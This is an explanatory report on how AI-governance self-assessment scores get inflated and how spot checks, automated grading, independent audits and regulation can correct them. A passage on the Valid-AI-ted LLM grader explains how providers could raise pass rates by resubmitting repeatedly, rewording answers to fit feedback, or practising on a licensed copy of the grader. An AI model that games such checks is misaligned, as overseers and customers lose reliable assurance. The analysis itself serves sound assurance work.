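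Some of the motives should also carry over, since a company that publishes its AI score to win customers is in a similar position to a defence contractor. The defence cases provide little evidence about how honestly a company will answer when it uses a free tool privately, because its position is different.

The criteria for AI are less settled, which makes inflation harder to measure. When NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, consulted on how to hold AI developers accountable, respondents disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on all the criteria. A government assessor can fairly easily check whether a contractor uses multi-factor authentication, but two competent assessors could disagree about whether the transport company's occasional drift checks amount to monitoring. If one scored the company at 30 and the other at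 38, it would be unfair to describe its own score of 40 as inflated by 10 points. A study of AI self-assessments would therefore need at least two outsiders to score each organisation separately, and it would need to measure how much their scores differ before comparing them with the organisation's own.

Defence contractors also face different incentives from respondents to AI benchmarks. They may lose work if they report a low score and face a fraud case if they report a false one. Most AI benchmarks have no payment attached, so respondents have less reason to lie, but also less reason to check their answers carefully. AI scores may therefore be inflated less often on purpose and more often through carelessness. Without checked scores, nobody knows which effect is larger or how much to subtract from the Australian average of 43 to correct it.

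## Checks that make scores harder to inflate

Organisations and benchmark owners can make scores harder to inflate, often for far less than an audit costs. Each available check deals with only some kinds of error.

### Rules for the respondent

An evidence rule allows full credit for an answer only if a document, record or measurement supports it. The SANS Institute prints one at the top of each part of its questionnaire. Under this rule, respondents who can describe a practice but can't point to "a document, policy, or metric" should give themselves at most 2 out of 5.

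This helps a respondent who sincerely believes that a lapsed practice is still followed. The transport company's chief information officer may think that customer service reviews the chatbot's conversations every week. A search for the weekly notes would show that nobody has written any for months.

However, a policy satisfies the SANS rule even if nobody follows it. A stricter rule would require an operating record, something that exists only because somebody carried out the practice, such as last month's drift results. A policy requiring monthly drift checks wouldn't qualify. But the stricter rule would score some firms too low. A firm whose owner personally reads every chatbot conversation may have excellent oversight and no record of it.

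SANS also leaves respondents to apply the rule themselves, and its questionnaire collects scores but not the supporting documents. If two organisations would each score 4 on all 15 questions but have evidence for only five answers, the one that follows the rule averages 2.7 and the one that ignores it averages 4.

GSMA tells operators to choose the lower level when they are unsure. This makes scores more comparable, because everyone settles doubts in the same direction. An operator that is unsure about six of the 20 items would average 0.3 of a level less by always choosing the lower level than by always choosing the higher. The instruction doesn't prevent confident mistakes, such as that of the Sera-Brynn clients who thought "mobile code" meant phones. It may also lower the most honest scores the most, because careful respondents notice more doubts than careless ones.

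### A second respondent and a signature

A second person who answers separately can reveal mistakes that the first would never notice. Suppose two respondents each get one in ten of the 45 Australian answers wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each answer is simply "implemented" or "not implemented", they will disagree on about eight:

45 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 8.1

If two people answer the 45 yes/no questions independently and each gets 10% wrong, they will both be wrong on fewer than one answer on average (45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.45). They will disagree on about eight, so the company can find nearly all the mistakes by checking those eight answers instead of all 45. It should settle each disagreement by looking for evidence. It would be quicker to count only the practices that both people claim, but a company with 12 real practices would then lose credit for about two of them.

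Two colleagues who complete the same assessment often make related mistakes. Both may have read the same policy or believed the same vendor, and if they share a bonus that depends on the score, both have a reason to exaggerate. The best second respondent is someone who works with the AI system every day and gains nothing from a high score.

An attestation is a signed statement by a named officer that the answers are true. It discourages carelessness and deliberate exaggeration because the officer could face consequences for false answers, though how serious these are depends on the setting. A US defence contractor that makes a false claim can face a fraud case, whereas an officer who signs a voluntary AI questionnaire may risk little more than embarrassment, at least until a customer relies on the answers in a contract.

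An officer's signature doesn't correct the answers to a question that everybody misread. It also adds little if the officer signs whatever the staff provide, and an officer who attests that the answers are true "to the best of my knowledge" takes less risk by knowing less. An attestation is more useful if it includes the date, the AI systems covered, the people who answered and which answers the officer has personally seen evidence for.

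### Spot checks and private scores

In a random spot check, somebody other than the respondent picks a few answers after the company has submitted them and asks for proof. Suppose the company has marked 17 practices as "implemented", but five of them don't exist. Checking three of the 17 gives a 68% chance of finding at least one false claim:

1 − (12 ÷ 17) × (11 ÷ 16) × (10 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.68

With five checks, the chance is 87%. Even occasional checks can change a respondent's incentives. The manager in the earlier example had no financial reason to inflate a score once the chance of being caught reached about 17%. A board that checked three answers one year in four would reach that level (0.25 × 0.68 = 0.17), as long as the manager didn't know which year it would be.

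Spot checks are much worse at finding a single false answer. If only one of the 17 claims is false, three checks will find it 18% of the time. The false claim could be that somebody monitors the recruitment system. The checker must also be able to recognise a record made up the night before, so short notice helps. And someone has to carry out the checks, which didn't happen with agencies' cybersecurity reports in New South Wales.

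Keeping a score private removes some of the reasons to inflate it. But privacy doesn't correct honest mistakes, and it prevents outsiders from challenging the score. A private score suits a company that is looking for its own weaknesses.

Private scores also tend to become public only when they are good, because companies can choose which results to publish. For example, RegScale, a compliance software company, issued a press release about its score of 97.7% from an automated grading service that reports scores privately.

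### Automated grading with Valid-AI-ted

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched Valid-AI-ted, the service that graded RegScale, for cloud providers on 11 June 2025. A provider submits its completed self-assessment questionnaire. A large language model grades the answers against the Alliance's guidance and returns a score for each question and each domain, a group of related controls. Providers that pass can display a badge on the Alliance's public registry. In November 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) extended the service to its questionnaire for AI.

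The model appears to receive only what the provider writes. Providers answer each question in the cloud questionnaire with "Yes", "No" or "NA" and have space to justify each answer (Cloud Security Alliance, 2024). The completed questionnaire is also the only thing that the Cloud Security Alliance's *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing* tells providers to submit for grading. When the service launched, Reavis described checking live evidence, such as audit logs and system settings, as a future goal.

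A model that grades answers can still spot a missing explanation, a contradiction, or an answer about phones to a question about mobile code. It can check thousands of questionnaires that customers would otherwise have to interpret themselves. But it can't tell whether a well-written answer is true. If the supplier of the transport company's chatbot wrote that a named team reviews drift results every Monday, the answer would look just as good if the team had never met. A supplier that holds the meeting but writes only "Yes, we monitor our models" might score lower.

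The Alliance's descriptions of the badge vary. The November announcement said the badge shows that a self-assessment has met benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". The first two are qualities of the writing. The launch announcement went further and promised assurance that the provider had "achieved a robust security baseline", which a model can't establish from the provider's account alone.

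A "Yes" may also mean less than customers expect. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allows providers to answer "Yes" for a control with minor gaps if they document the gaps, a plan to fix them and target dates. This is stricter than the Australian tool, which gives half credit for plans without requiring a date, but customers have to read the explanation to learn of the gaps.

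Neither announcement gives the pass mark. RegScale's badge shows only that the pass mark was no higher than 97.7% at the time. The Alliance calls the grading "objective" and "accurate" but doesn't cite any test of its accuracy. In a basic test, experienced assessors would grade the same questionnaires, and their scores would be compared with the model's. A harder test would compare the model's scores with what assessors found when they inspected the controls. The Alliance could also submit the same completed questionnaire 20 times to see how much the score varies by chance.

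This variation matters because providers can try again. According to the launch announcement, members of the Alliance may submit as often as they like, free of charge. Non-members pay $595 and may resubmit up to ten times, which makes eleven tries including the first. (An undated fee page, Cloud Security Alliance's *Submit to the STAR Registry*, instead allows up to ten scoring attempts within a year.)

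Suppose a weak questionnaire has a 20% chance of passing on each try, a sound one has an 80% chance, and the tries are independent. The chance of passing at least once in n tries is 1 − 0.8ⁿ for the weak questionnaire and 1 − 0.2ⁿ for the sound one. The last column of the table assumes that equal numbers of weak and sound providers apply and keep trying until they pass or run out of tries.

| Tries allowed | Weak questionnaire passes | Sound questionnaire passes | Share of badges held by weak providers |
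|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 96% | 27% |
| 3 | 49% | 99% | 33% |
| 10 | 89% | Almost 100% | 47% |
| 11 | 91% | Almost 100% | 48% |

With eleven tries, the badge would hardly distinguish weak providers from sound ones. The percentages are invented, and the real effect could be smaller or larger. Resubmitting an unchanged questionnaire won't help if the model gives it nearly the same score every time. But providers get feedback on every control, so a provider that rewrites its answers to suit the feedback may have a better chance on each new try.

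The limit on tries may not matter much either. The Alliance offers the scoring rubric and the prompts to software companies that license its cloud framework. A provider with access to a licensed product could practise on a copy of the grader before submitting.

The Alliance replies that resubmission helps organisations improve. Feedback might lead a provider to discover that nobody reviews its access logs, start reviewing them and submit a truthful new answer. Resubmission also helps a sound provider that explained itself badly the first time, as the table shows. These reasons justify a second or third try, but not unlimited ones. A provider can rewrite an answer in minutes but usually needs weeks to fix a control. The Alliance could distinguish real fixes from rewording by publishing the number of tries and asking providers to state what had changed in the organisation for each changed answer.

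In *Beyond Badge-Selling*, Catteddu (2026), the Alliance's chief technology officer, concedes that "every process can be gamed" and blames some of the cheating on the cost of compliance, with annual audits that run to tens of thousands of dollars. He places automated validation between self-assessment and assessment by an outside person. He also warns that when documentation counts for more than practice, "the market naturally optimizes for paperwork, not security". This warning also applies to Valid-AI-ted as long as it grades only written answers.

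### Testing someone else's score

A company often has to judge a score it had no part in producing. Suppose a staffing agency with 300 employees, which uses AI to shortlist job applicants, wants a contract with the transport company. Its bid includes a score of 83 from the Australian tool, which makes the agency "Leading". The agency scored 52 a year earlier.

The transport company should first ask for the answers to all 45 practices, the date, the AI systems covered and the respondent's job. The total alone gives it nothing to check. It can then look for three signs of inflation:

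- **Uniformly high marks.** Even strong organisations are usually uneven. Among the "Leading" organisations in the 2025 survey by Fifth Quadrant, 90% had an AI risk or governance committee, but only half had assessed vendors' claims. The unevenness shows up in single practices and can disappear in the dimension scores, where these organisations averaged 16 or 17 out of 20 on all five.
- **Policies without operating records.** An agency that monitors its shortlisting system should be able to produce last month's results as easily as its monitoring policy.
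- **A jump before a tender.** One practice is worth 2.2 points on average, so a rise of 31 points takes about 14 practices introduced from nothing, or twice as many that the agency had already planned. The agency may have worked hard to win the contract, in which case it should know when each practice began.

None of these signs proves that a score is inflated, so the next step is to ask for proof of five answers.

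| Answer | Proof to ask for | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Staff monitor live AI systems | Results from the last three months and the response to the latest warning | A monitoring policy |
| Staff test the systems regularly | Dated results for the versions now in use | A vendor's brochure |
| A person can step in | A log of decisions that staff changed, or a demonstration | An organisation chart |
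| People harmed by the system have recourse | A record of complaints, with dates and outcomes | An email address |
| Staff review the system for bias | Selection rates for different groups and the date of the last review | A statement of principles |

These five affect what happens to applicants while the system is running. They are also fairly rare, so a larger share of the claims to have them is likely to be false. Suppose one in ten organisations without a practice claims to have it. If 30% of organisations have it, 7 of every 37 claims are false, but if 80% have it, only 2 of every 82 are. Fifth Quadrant found that far fewer of the tool's users offered recourse than had a governance committee, so a doubtful claim about recourse deserves more attention than one about a committee.

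The agency has good test results and a log of applicants whom recruiters restored to the shortlist after the system had rejected them. It has only a policy as evidence of monitoring, and it sends the vendor's brochure as evidence on bias. It gives an email address for recourse, but nobody answers a test complaint sent there.

These three failures undermine seven answers, because the Australian questionnaire lists several closely related practices. Without any monitoring results, the agency can't support its claims to monitor its systems, audit their performance or track outcomes for customers and employees. Without a working complaints process, it can't show that it offers recourse or a formal process for challenging decisions. Without selection rates, it can't show that it has reviewed its systems for bias or chosen fairness measures. The transport company therefore strikes out all seven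 answers and recalculates the score with the published rule.

| Dimension | Reported: implemented / planned | Reported score | Answers struck out | Score after striking out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability and Oversight | 10 / 2 | 16.9 | 0 | 16.9 |
| Safety and Resilience | 8 / 2 | 16.4 | 3 | 10.9 |
| Transparency | 6 / 1 | 16.3 | 0 | 16.3 |
| Fairness | 5 / 2 | 17.1 | 2 | 11.4 |
| Explainability and Contestability | 4 / 2 | 16.7 | 2 | 10.0 |
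| Total | 33 / 9 | 83.3 | 7 | 65.5 |

The agency falls from "Leading" to "Implementing". It might argue that a monitoring policy is at least a plan to monitor, and ask for half credit. If the transport company agreed to this for all seven answers, the agency would score 74.4 and still be "Leading". The transport company should decide what counts as a plan before it sees the evidence, and could reasonably insist on a named owner, a budget and a date. If the agency's nine reported plans also fail that test, its score falls to 54.7.

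Even 65.5 may be too high, because 24 of the agency's claims remain unchecked. Three of the five checked claims failed, but that doesn't show how many of the other 24 are false, because the transport company chose the five for their importance and not at random. Checking a few of the 24 at random would give a better idea.

The transport company shouldn't compare the reduced score with the survey average of 43 either, because nobody removed unsupported answers from the survey. It would be fairer to compare it with the scores of other bidders that have had to prove the same five answers. A rival that reported 70 and could support all five would now be ahead of the agency.

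## How an independent audit differs

When the transport company tested the staffing agency's answers, it decided for itself what to ask for and what was good enough. An independent auditor follows a stricter procedure. An audit costs far more than a questionnaire, and an auditor who needs the audited company's business may still be too lenient.

### One control from start to finish

Suppose the transport company now checks the recruitment model for drift every week instead of occasionally, and asks an auditor to examine last year's checks.

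The auditor starts with the criteria, the written standard that the control has to meet. Here, the criteria might require the data team to compare the model's recent results with a baseline every week, record the outcome, and investigate any difference above a set limit. The auditor and the company agree the criteria before anyone looks at the evidence, so neither can adjust them to suit the result. When GAO audited the US defence department's plans for checking contractors' cybersecurity, its criteria were seven elements of a good strategy that it had identified in earlier work. By contrast, a respondent to the Australian questionnaire decides what counts as a "robust" process while answering.

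The scope comes next, and might be every version of the recruitment model that the company ran from January to December. A company can get a clean audit by leaving out its worst system, so a customer should read the scope before the conclusion. The Australian tool has the opposite problem, because the company has to give one answer for both the recruitment model and the chatbot.

The auditor then needs access to the drift results, the alerts and the people who handle them. This can be difficult with a purchased model, because the vendor may hold some of the records and the contract may not entitle the company to share them. An auditor who can't get the evidence should report that, whereas a self-assessment respondent who lacks it can still choose "implemented" based on what the vendor's salesperson said.

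Sampling makes a big difference. There should be 52 weekly results, but suppose the team skipped 13 weeks. If the company picks eight results to show, it will pick eight good ones. If the auditor picks eight weeks at random, there is a 92% chance that at least one has no result:

1 − (39 ÷ 52) × (38 ÷ 51) × … × (32 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.92

A respondent doesn't have to look at any of the 52.

Records show that somebody ran the check, but not that the check works. The auditor can ask the analyst to repeat one week's check and compare the result with the record. A harder test is to give a copy of the system a batch of applications unlike those it usually gets and see whether the check raises an alert. Interviews reveal facts that nobody wrote down, such as that the alerts go to a manager who left in June. A respondent might know this too, but an online questionnaire has no follow-up question that would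 prompt them to mention it.

After spotting a gap in the sample, the auditor looks at the whole year and writes a finding that covers what happened, how that differs from the criteria, the cause and the consequence. In this case, the team missed 13 of 52 checks because only one analyst knew how to run them, and the model once went five weeks without a check. The company can dispute the facts before the auditor finalises the report.

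The auditor concludes that the control did not meet the criteria throughout the year. On the Australian questionnaire, the company would probably have chosen "implemented" and earned the full 1.8 points. That answer wouldn't be dishonest, since 39 checks are much better than none, but the company wouldn't have learned that it needs to train a second analyst. Even a favourable audit conclusion isn't a guarantee, since the standards GAO follows require enough evidence for "a reasonable basis" and a sample can miss something.

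Finally, somebody has to check that the company has fixed the problem. GAO made three recommendations about the defence programme in 2021 and later confirmed that the department had implemented them all. With a self-assessment, the next check comes when somebody fills in the questionnaire again, and that person may know nothing about last year's answers.

### Liability, publication, cost and time

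The defence programme that GAO audited, Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), allows a fairly direct comparison because the 110 requirements are the same whether a contractor assesses itself or an outside firm does.

| | Australian AI self-assessment | Defence self-assessment | Defence outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evidence | The respondent, who may not look at any | The contractor | The assessor |
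| Who answers for a false result | Usually nobody | The contractor | The contractor, and the assessor for its own work |
| Who sees the result | The company | The defence department | The defence department |
| Estimated cost for a small firm | Free, apart from staff time | About $34,000 | About $102,000 |
| How often | Whenever the company likes | Every three years, with a yearly confirmation | Every three years, with a yearly confirmation |

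A contractor remains responsible for its own compliance after passing an outside assessment. It must confirm every year that it meets the requirements, and it could face a fraud case if that confirmation is false. The assessor answers separately to The Cyber AB, which enforces a code of conduct.

GAO publishes its full audit reports, whereas many private audits produce only a certificate. A customer who sees the transport company's certificate but not the report wouldn't learn about the 13 missing weeks.

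An outside assessment costs about three times as much as a self-assessment, according to defence department estimates relayed by SSE, an IT vendor. The estimates, shown in the table, exclude technology upgrades, staff time and the cost of fixing any gaps.

The total cost of compliance is much higher. The US Small Business Administration's *News release 26-73* (2026) puts it at up to about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment, and up to about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. So about two-thirds of the larger figure would remain without the outside assessor. Washington Technology's *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that people confuse the cost of proving they have the controls with the cost of the controls themselves, which contractors have been required to have since 2017. Similarly, the transport company's weekly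 drift checks take an analyst's time whether or not an auditor looks at them.

Still, the $205,200 difference between the two routes is about twice the department's estimate for the outside assessment itself. Firms may spend more on documents and consultants when they know an outsider will assess them. Not all of that spending improves security, since some of it only makes security easier to demonstrate.

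Audits are also slow. GAO's took from December 2024 to March 2026, although it covered a national programme rather than one company. The Australian survey took 15 minutes. An auditor who wants to see a year of drift results has to wait until the company has them. If a company began monitoring last month, an auditor can assess whether the process is well designed, but not yet whether staff keep it up.

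### Routes for AI systems

A supplier on the Cloud Security Alliance's registry can move from Level 1, a self-assessment, to Level 2, which requires an outside assessment. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes several ways to do this. The supplier can build on certification to ISO/IEC 27001 (an international standard for managing information security), ISO/IEC 42001 (its equivalent for managing AI), or both. It can also use a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls. In each case, the outside assessment also covers the Alliance's own list of AI controls.

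A customer therefore needs to know which route a supplier took. The vendor of the transport company's chatbot could reach Level 2 through the information security standard without a certified system for managing AI. The Cloud Security Alliance also requires every Level 2 supplier's questionnaire to pass Valid-AI-ted, the automated grader, so part of the process still depends on how well the supplier describes itself.

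ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. An outside certification body first examines the documents, then visits to see whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, and the certification body normally returns every year. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for certification bodies, including what their auditors need to know about AI. Without such rules, a firm that had only audited factories or data centres could certify a company's AI management without understanding model drift.

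Certifying the management system doesn't show that a model is safe. The Alliance describes ISO/IEC 42001 certification as showing that "the management system exists". Suppose the transport company's policy is to investigate when the recruitment model's error rate rises by more than 30%. The rate rises by 25% and stays there. The team runs all 52 checks, records them properly and correctly takes no action, so an auditor could find that the company follows its policy, even though the model turns away more good applicants than it did a year ago. A good auditor might ask why the company chose 30%, but somebody has to test the model to find out how many applicants it wrongly rejects.

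The certificate is still useful. The standard requires a company to review its own performance, so one with a working management system is more likely to notice that 30% was a bad choice. But a customer who wants to know whether the recruitment model treats people fairly should also ask for test results.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider can sell a high-risk AI system. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself through a procedure called internal control. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration of conformity. For biometric systems such as facial recognition, an outside body, called a notified body, must do the assessment unless the provider has fully applied recognised European standards.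 AI that is part of a product such as a medical device goes through whatever outside assessment the law on that product already requires.

Internal control is a self-assessment, but a much more demanding one than the Australian tool. The provider must keep detailed documentation that regulators can demand, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the requirements. The duty falls on the supplier of the recruitment system. A company that only uses the system has other obligations, such as monitoring how it performs. Most of these rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as recruitment until as late as December 2027. A company that sells to or operates in Europe should check which date now applies.

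### Audits and outside grades for frontier developers

The stakes are higher for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and auditing them is harder. The most important evidence, such as internal test results and unreleased models, is also what they guard most closely. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 paper on third-party assessment, proposes giving auditors deep but secure access to this material. It sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

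An ordinary audit assumes that most records are genuine. If the transport company's analyst invented 13 drift results to fill the gaps, an auditor who only compared the dates with the calendar wouldn't notice. To catch this, the auditor would need evidence that the analyst can't easily alter, such as the computer system's log of when each check ran. Requiring such evidence makes the highest level much more expensive, and few companies outside frontier AI would need it.

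Legislators have been reluctant to make such audits compulsory. California's SB 53, which regulates frontier AI developers, passed in September 2025 without the yearly independent audits that an earlier draft would have required from 2030. The law instead requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can at least compare what a company does with what it promised.

Outsiders also grade the developers without auditing them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives each company letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, received grades in the D range.

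The Index avoids the main weakness of self-assessment, because companies don't grade themselves, and it puts their grades side by side. But the experts work from public information and a questionnaire that companies can decline to answer. They can see that a developer has published a policy on monitoring its live models, but they can't pick eight weeks and ask for the monitoring results. The grades may therefore be too low for a secretive company with good practices and too high for one with impressive documents. The Institute also campaigns, so its choice of questions deserves scrutiny, though the panel does the grading.

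### Whether auditors report the truth

Audits are only useful if auditors report what they find. The best test of this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where heavily polluting plants must have an outside audit every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

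Under the usual system, a plant chose its auditor, negotiated the price and paid it. Auditors visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent their reports to the plant and the regulator. On paper, auditors had to renew their licences every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports.

Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the experiment, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. At that price, many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the readings.

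The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers left 240 under the usual system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
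- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the usual system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that had stayed in it, without warning the auditors. In 29% of audits at these plants, the auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would pass without raising suspicion.

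Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%. The auditors reported higher pollution, and the plants then reduced it. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at these plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports put those plants at risk of the regulator's harshest penalties, which it kept for readings far above the limit.

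Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new terms, so better auditors don't explain the difference. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, repeat visits have little effect if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to win work, and higher pay has little effect if nobody checks the readings.

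The experiment shows that an audit can be badly wrong when the audited company picks and pays the auditor, as companies normally do for ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports. It doesn't show that audits are more truthful than self-assessments, because nobody asked the plants to report their own pollution for comparison. The error rate may differ in AI. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard measurement method, so the colleges could prove an auditor wrong. Auditors of AI work to vaguer criteria, which makes leniency harder to detect. But a certification body with customers around the world may have more to lose from a scandal than a small audit firm in Gujarat.

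Some of the changes would be easy to copy. The transport company could choose the staffing agency's auditor, pay a fixed fee and recover it through the contract price. A benchmark owner could collect the same fee from every participant that wants an audited score, assign auditors at random and have a second auditor repeat one audit in five. Both arrangements would cost more than letting the agency find the cheapest auditor. In Gujarat the fixed fee was nearly double the usual price, not counting the repeat visits.

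New York City's law on hiring algorithms, enforced since July 2023, has a different weakness. It requires employers using certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool picks good employees, how it treats older or disabled applicants, or whether anyone monitors it for drift.

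*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking New York City's audit law, which covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement. But employers decide whether their own tools fall under the law, and an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores it. Enforcement was also weak. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 in the same group.

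Gujarat had a similar problem. Each year about 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no audit, even though they could be closed for it. They usually claimed that the requirement didn't apply to them. The new terms made auditors more honest but did not clearly make more plants file. A legal duty to have an audit therefore needs a clear rule on who is covered and someone to check that they comply.

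### The case against compulsory audits

Compulsory audits can also be too expensive or require more auditors than exist. The US defence department gave both reasons on 13 July 2026, when it suspended a plan to have outside firms assess many of its contractors.

Since November 2025, contractors bidding for relevant work have had to post a self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, the department had planned to require outside assessments for many contracts that involve sensitive information. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), issued under its secondary name, Department of War, announced that the self-assessments would stay but that the outside assessments and all later stages were suspended. During the suspension, the department will rely on self-assessments and a limited number of assessments by its own staff. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*,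 a law firm's analysis, adds that officials must remove outside assessments from open tenders and, in time, from existing contracts.

The department argues that small firms will stop bidding if they can't afford to comply, which leaves the military with fewer suppliers and less competition. A $102,000 assessment is a minor expense for a large weapons manufacturer, but it could wipe out the profit on a small firm's only defence contract. A Senate bill would offer grants of up to $100,000, about the cost of one assessment, but its $50 million budget would fund only 500 grants of that size. The SBA counts more than 120,000 small firms that the planned requirements would have affected. The bill stalled in July, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a record kept by a compliance software company.

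The shortage of assessors was just as serious. SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* quotes the department's memo on "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity". By the end of March 2026, the 103 authorised firms had issued 1,074 certificates. Jenner & Block estimated that more than 100,000 contractors would eventually need an assessment. With one assessment every three years, that is about 33,000 a year, or more than 320 per firm. Even working alone, each of the 633 individual assessors certified by December 2025 would have had to complete about one a week.

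*War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026) reported that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said there were too few assessors to do the work by November. That somewhat overstates the urgency, because the Cyber AB had explained two weeks earlier that November was when the requirement could begin to appear in new contracts, not a deadline for every contractor. But the backlog would have come eventually. Experts had said in May that the programme needed thousands of assessors, according to *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026).

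Better planning might have avoided some of this. GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had not worked out what to do if private firms couldn't meet the demand. Adding assessors would still have been slow, because each firm first had to pass an assessment by the department's own staff. A government that required AI audits would probably face a worse shortage, since auditors would need to understand both auditing and AI.

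Davies also wants the programme to rely less on assessments made at a single point in time (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). She is right that such assessments go out of date. An auditor could approve the transport company's drift checks in June, and the analyst who runs them could resign in July. But a self-assessment also describes a single point in time, and nobody outside the company has looked at the evidence. Continuous automated monitoring would address her objection better than going back to self-assessment would.

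The suspension also leaves the department depending on scores that many contractors don't trust, as *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported five weeks later. The threat of prosecution remains, and Jenner & Block think it may grow now that self-assessment is the main check. However, prosecutors can punish a false score only after the contractor has had access to sensitive information.

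As a compromise, the department could have outsiders assess a random 5% of the 100,000 contractors each year, which would take 5,000 assessments instead of 33,000. But a contractor with only a 5% chance of an audit would still gain from inflating its score unless it expected a penalty of more than 20 times the benefit. LOGZONE, one of the contractors accused of fraud, paid back only about three-quarters of what it had received. To deter deliberate fraud, audits on this scale would therefore need much larger penalties or would have to focus on the contractors with the most sensitive information. Random audits would still provide a fair estimate of how far self-reported scores are from the truth, which nobody has now.

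Customers can also require audits without a government rule. In April 2026, the missile division of the defence manufacturer L3Harris asked suppliers handling sensitive information for proof of certification by 30 July. Secureframe notes that the suspension doesn't oblige companies like L3Harris to drop their own requirements. Under a different approach that Lockheed Martin took in July, suppliers skip its risk survey if they either hold an outside certificate or report a self-assessment against the 110 requirements. This is cheaper for small suppliers, but it gives them no reason to pay for an audit.

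The department gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. By September it had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, totalling over 10,000 pages, and Davies said that more than half supported the suspension. Firms that would have had to pay for assessments had a clear incentive to respond. The Cyber AB, whose role depends on outside assessment, told the task force that it supported cutting unnecessary costs and duplicate paperwork but rejected the idea that the programme was bureaucratic. In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). The suspension was still in place in December, when a Florida assessment firm sued the department for imposing it without public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit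 requirements*, 2026).

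## Acting on the result

Once a company trusts its score, it has to decide what to fix first. Starting with the area where it is furthest behind the peer average is easy to explain to a board, but can leave the most dangerous gap open.

### Which gap to close first

The staffing agency scored 65.5, against a survey average of 43, after the transport company struck out the agency's unsupported answers. It scored at or above the average in all five dimensions, including Safety and Resilience, where it has 10.9 points against an average of 8. If the agency aimed only to match its peers, it would not need to change anything, even though it can't show that anybody monitors the system that shortlists applicants.

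Comparing single practices doesn't help either, because most peers have the same gap. The table ranks four of the agency's gaps in two ways, assuming the agency also doesn't monitor industry standards. The percentages, reported by Fifth Quadrant, are for users of the Australian tool.

| Missing practice | Users that have it | What could happen without it | Rank by peers | Rank by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
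| Monitoring industry standards | 47% | The agency hears late about a new standard | 1 | 4 |
| Reviewing data and algorithms for bias | 32% | The system keeps rejecting one group unfairly | 2 | 2 |
| Recourse for people harmed | 21% | A rejected applicant can't get a mistake corrected | 3 | 3 |
| Catching drift and other faults in live systems | 20% | A new fault continues for months | 4 | 1 |

To rank gaps by harm, the agency can estimate how many people a fault would affect, how badly, and for how long before anybody noticed. Suppose an update makes the screening system wrongly reject 10 applicants a week. If nobody checks until the annual review, the fault will last 26 weeks on average and affect 260 people. With a monthly check, it would last about two weeks and affect 20. These figures are invented, but even rough estimates can distinguish a gap that keeps people out of jobs from one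 that delays some reading.

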